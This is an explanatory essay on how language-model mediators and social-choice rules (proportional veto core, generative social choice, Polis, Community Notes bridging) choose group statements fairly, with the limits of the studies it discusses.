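The Habermas Machine chooses statements with the Schulze method, which follows majority preferences. Its statements gave minorities at least their proportional weight on average, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) seeks a guarantee that holds for every group. It proposes using the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition with 30 percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70 percent of the possible statements. In general, the share of statements that they all prefer must be greater than one minus the coalition's share of the group. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

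This may protect a minority less than it seems to. In the example with three supporters and two opponents, the opponents make up 40 percent of the group, so they can block A only if they prefer more than 60 percent of the statements to it. If A and B are the only statements, the opponents prefer only B, which is half of them, so they cannot block A. The supporters need to prefer just over 40 percent, so they can block B. If there are instead ten drafts, three like A and seven like B, the opponents prefer 70 percent of the drafts to any draft like A and can block all three. The minority's protection therefore depends on what the language model tends to write. If its drafts mostly favor one side, that side gains power without any change in the members' opinions. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the members.

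Their algorithm draws a large number of drafts, picks a member at random, and removes that member's least favorite draft. It repeats the last two steps until one draft remains. They prove that this last draft is very probably in the core, or close to it, and that the number of drafts needed doesn't grow with the number of members. By their formula, coming within 10 percentage points of the blocking threshold with 95 percent certainty takes about 10,800 drafts. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They assume that members can correctly identify their least favorite remaining draft. Few people would read thousands of drafts, so in practice a model would probably have to predict their answers.

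They tested the idea with language models playing 100 personas, each of which supplied one statement per topic. The selection rules worked from only 20 personas and 20 statements. The table shows how far the chosen statement on abortion fell short of the core. The shortfall is how many percentage points, on average, the blocking threshold would have to rise before no coalition could block the statement.

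| Method | Mixed personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on vetoes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Statement picked at random | 6.1 | 17.5 |
| Language model that knows only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Language model that reads descriptions of the 20 personas | 0.3 | 10.7 |

The Schulze method fell short by only 1.1 points with the mixed personas, so the majority rule did little harm on average in this test. The right-hand column is more relevant to like-minded groups. When all the personas were conservative, a language model that wrote about abortion without information about them did worse than a random choice among their own statements. It may have written a consensus statement for the general public instead. Such a mediator might appear to moderate a like-minded group while misstating what its members agree on. The problem was much smaller on some other topics, such as healthcare.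 Chooi and colleagues used personas throughout this test, and personas in other studies have matched real opinion poorly.

### Several statements in proportion to support

A group that can't agree on one statement could publish several. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method for choosing a fixed number of statements that represent a population fairly. With 100 people and five statements, each statement stands for 20 people. The result is unfair if at least 20 people would all give some other possible statement a rating of, say, 5 or more, but all rate the one assigned to them below 5. The method satisfies this standard, called *balanced justified representation*, as follows:

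1. Find a statement and 20 people such that the least satisfied of the 20 is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who are left.

The proof assumes that a language model can read everyone's opinions at once, predict everyone's ratings perfectly, and write the best possible statement for any set of people. If the model could read only an eighth of the opinions at a time, the guarantee could require almost 7 million requests to the model in the worst case for 1,000 people and five statements.

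In the worst case, preferences are so strange that almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are enough, with high probability, if preferences have a limited *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of people in which every possible subset has a statement that its members rate above some level and the rest of the group doesn't. The required sample doesn't grow with the population, but it grows at least with the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling that number makes the sample at least 16 times as large.

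The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, even when its assumptions hold. Under it, a group of 20 people who share a view has no valid complaint if one member is satisfied, even if the other 19 are badly represented.

In a test on abortion policy, 100 Americans described their views at length and GPT-4o produced five statements. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then assigned 20 people to each one, choosing the assignment with the best overall fit. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements. Assigning people after seeing their ratings made both figures more favorable.

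Prediction errors matter more than the small gap between the two lists suggests. In the same study, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how errors weaken the guarantee. If predictions can be wrong by up to β points and the model's best statement can be δ points worse than the ideal one, a group may have to be more than 2β + δ points worse off before the guarantee protects it. If each error can be as large as one point, that threshold is three points, or half the length of a seven-point scale. They also proved that no method can avoid this loss in the worst case.

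*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models are weak at predicting people's preferences on contested topics, where methods that rely on these predictions would be most useful. Fish and colleagues had more success, correctly ordering 87 percent of pairs of ratings, perhaps because their participants spent a median of 26 minutes explaining their views. They suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on predictions. Participants vote on the final list and on one another's statements, and the organizers adopt the list only if the votes reveal no unfairly treated group.

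A report can also mislead by giving opposing views statements of equal length, which makes a group split nine to one look evenly divided. Boehmer and colleagues therefore divide the text in proportion to support, so the majority view in that group gets nine-tenths of it. Their system scored better than simpler methods on four datasets, including comments from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about improving their city. But GPT-4o, not the residents, gave the scores, and it also ran the system.

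Some weaker standards leave much of the list unconstrained. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of choosing seven opinions under ordinary justified representation. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the rule, so the other five could be anything. An organizer could fill those places with more versions of the majority view and still claim the list was representative.

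### Maps of opinion groups

Polis, an online consultation tool, maps disagreement without settling it. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and differ. Taiwan used it in a consultation on regulating Uber, and Anthropic used it with about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a language model.

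*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyzes 119 Polis conversations with nearly 7 million votes and finds that the resulting map depends on the software's design and the organizers' choices as well as participants' opinions. The software always reports between two and five groups, so even participants who agreed on almost everything would appear as at least two groups. Each new grouping starts from the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. Organizers also write the first statements and decide which later ones to accept, and participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Gelauff recommends that organizers analyze the votes again after a conversation closes.

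Polis also highlights statements that win approval in every group. This protects a group from being outvoted only if the software has recognized it as one. In a randomized trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff cites, people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by Polis's.

A map of opinion groups might itself affect polarization. Participants learn which camp they belong to and what its members typically think, and self-categorization theory predicts that this could move them toward that position. But they also see where the camps agree, and no one can pressure them in a reply, which could counteract that shift. The voting records can't show which effect is stronger because they don't include a private measure of opinion from before the conversation.

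### Rewarding agreement across camps

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Until February 2022, X displayed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favorable. It then switched to a *bridging algorithm*, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The algorithm models each rating as

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

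and displays a note if its estimated helpfulness reaches 0.40. Suppose that a favorable rating counts as 1 and an unfavorable one as 0, and that the baseline and leniency add up to 0.5. Left-leaning raters have a position of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If 90 left-leaning raters approve of a note and 10 right-leaning raters reject it, the old rule displays it. In the new model, a helpfulness of 0 and a note position of −0.5 explain all 100 ratings, so the note stays hidden. If everyone approves, the estimated helpfulness is 0.5 and the note appears. The actual algorithm has further adjustments, but this is how it discounts one-sided support.

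To see whether the rule affects behavior, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors in the months before and after the change. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, including among those active in both periods. The negative share of their ratings of one another rose from 32 to 39 percent, but the negative ratings followed camp lines less closely.

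This doesn't show that anyone's political opinions became more moderate. The positions come from the ratings, and X had told contributors about the new rule. New contributors had to rate notes in line with the eventual consensus before they could write their own, so some may have learned to rate strategically. The study had no control group, and other changes on the platform could explain part of the result. Bertani and colleagues also asked ten outside evaluators to judge 160 notes. Notes from after the change scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

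Requiring agreement across camps leaves many posts without a visible note. X displays a note on only about 13 percent of posts that have at least one proposed note, and it appears an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of the sharing is over. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that displayed notes on high-stakes topics often disappear, and that accurate but politically sensitive notes often stay hidden. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a few very active raters can also affect which notes remain visible. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, identifies the same risk of neglecting true but contentious claims on X's and Meta's platforms, because Meta modeled its program on X's.

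The risk is greater for questions of value. If a note about a fact is hidden, readers may still find its source elsewhere. A mediator that used bridging to select moral arguments would drop any argument that only one camp accepted, however good it was. This might exclude arguments that most of the group had never heard, which are what a like-minded group needs.

### Three ways to report the result

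Suppose three members of a five-person group think time on the waiting list should count most in allocating kidneys, and the other two think added years of life should. All agree that both should count. Their report could take three forms.

| Report | What it might say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One consensus statement | Both waiting time and added years should count. | That the group disagreed about which matters more |
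| Statements in proportion to support | Three-fifths of the text argues for giving waiting time priority, two-fifths for added years. | What both sides could accept |
| Consensus with recorded dissent | Both should count. Three of us would give waiting time priority; two would not, because it could cost years of life. | Objections that the drafter considered minor |

The third is probably the most useful for an organization that has to act, since it shows both what everyone accepts and where a decision would override someone. Zaghouani proposes a version in which every draft includes at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line that describes an unresolved conflict of values.

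Recording dissent would work better if objecting took no more effort than signing, whereas on the appeals courts it takes more. An AI mediator could draft the dissent from a member's critique and let her correct it. She would need to check it carefully, because, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* notes, recent work has found that language models' summaries of deliberation under-represent minority voices. If all five members had favored waiting time, there would have been no dissent to record in any format.

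### Fair representation and opinion drift

All of these rules take members' opinions as given. If five people who started at 5 on a seven-point scale all moved to 7 during a discussion, a strongly worded statement would represent them fairly, and every rule in the first table would probably choose it. Checking the statement against their final opinions would not reveal the shift.

The studies of minority guarantees could not detect such a shift, because none surveyed people before and after a discussion. Bertani and colleagues followed the same people over time, but recorded their ratings of notes rather than their views on the issues.

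The form of the report could still influence opinions. People who read A as their group's joint statement learn a more one-sided norm than people who read B, and some may move toward it. Recording dissent in the report might weaken that effect by showing that the group was divided. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to different rules or report formats and comparing members' private views before and after. They would first have to check that the rules chose noticeably different statements, because the rules in the experiment by Bakker and colleagues did not.
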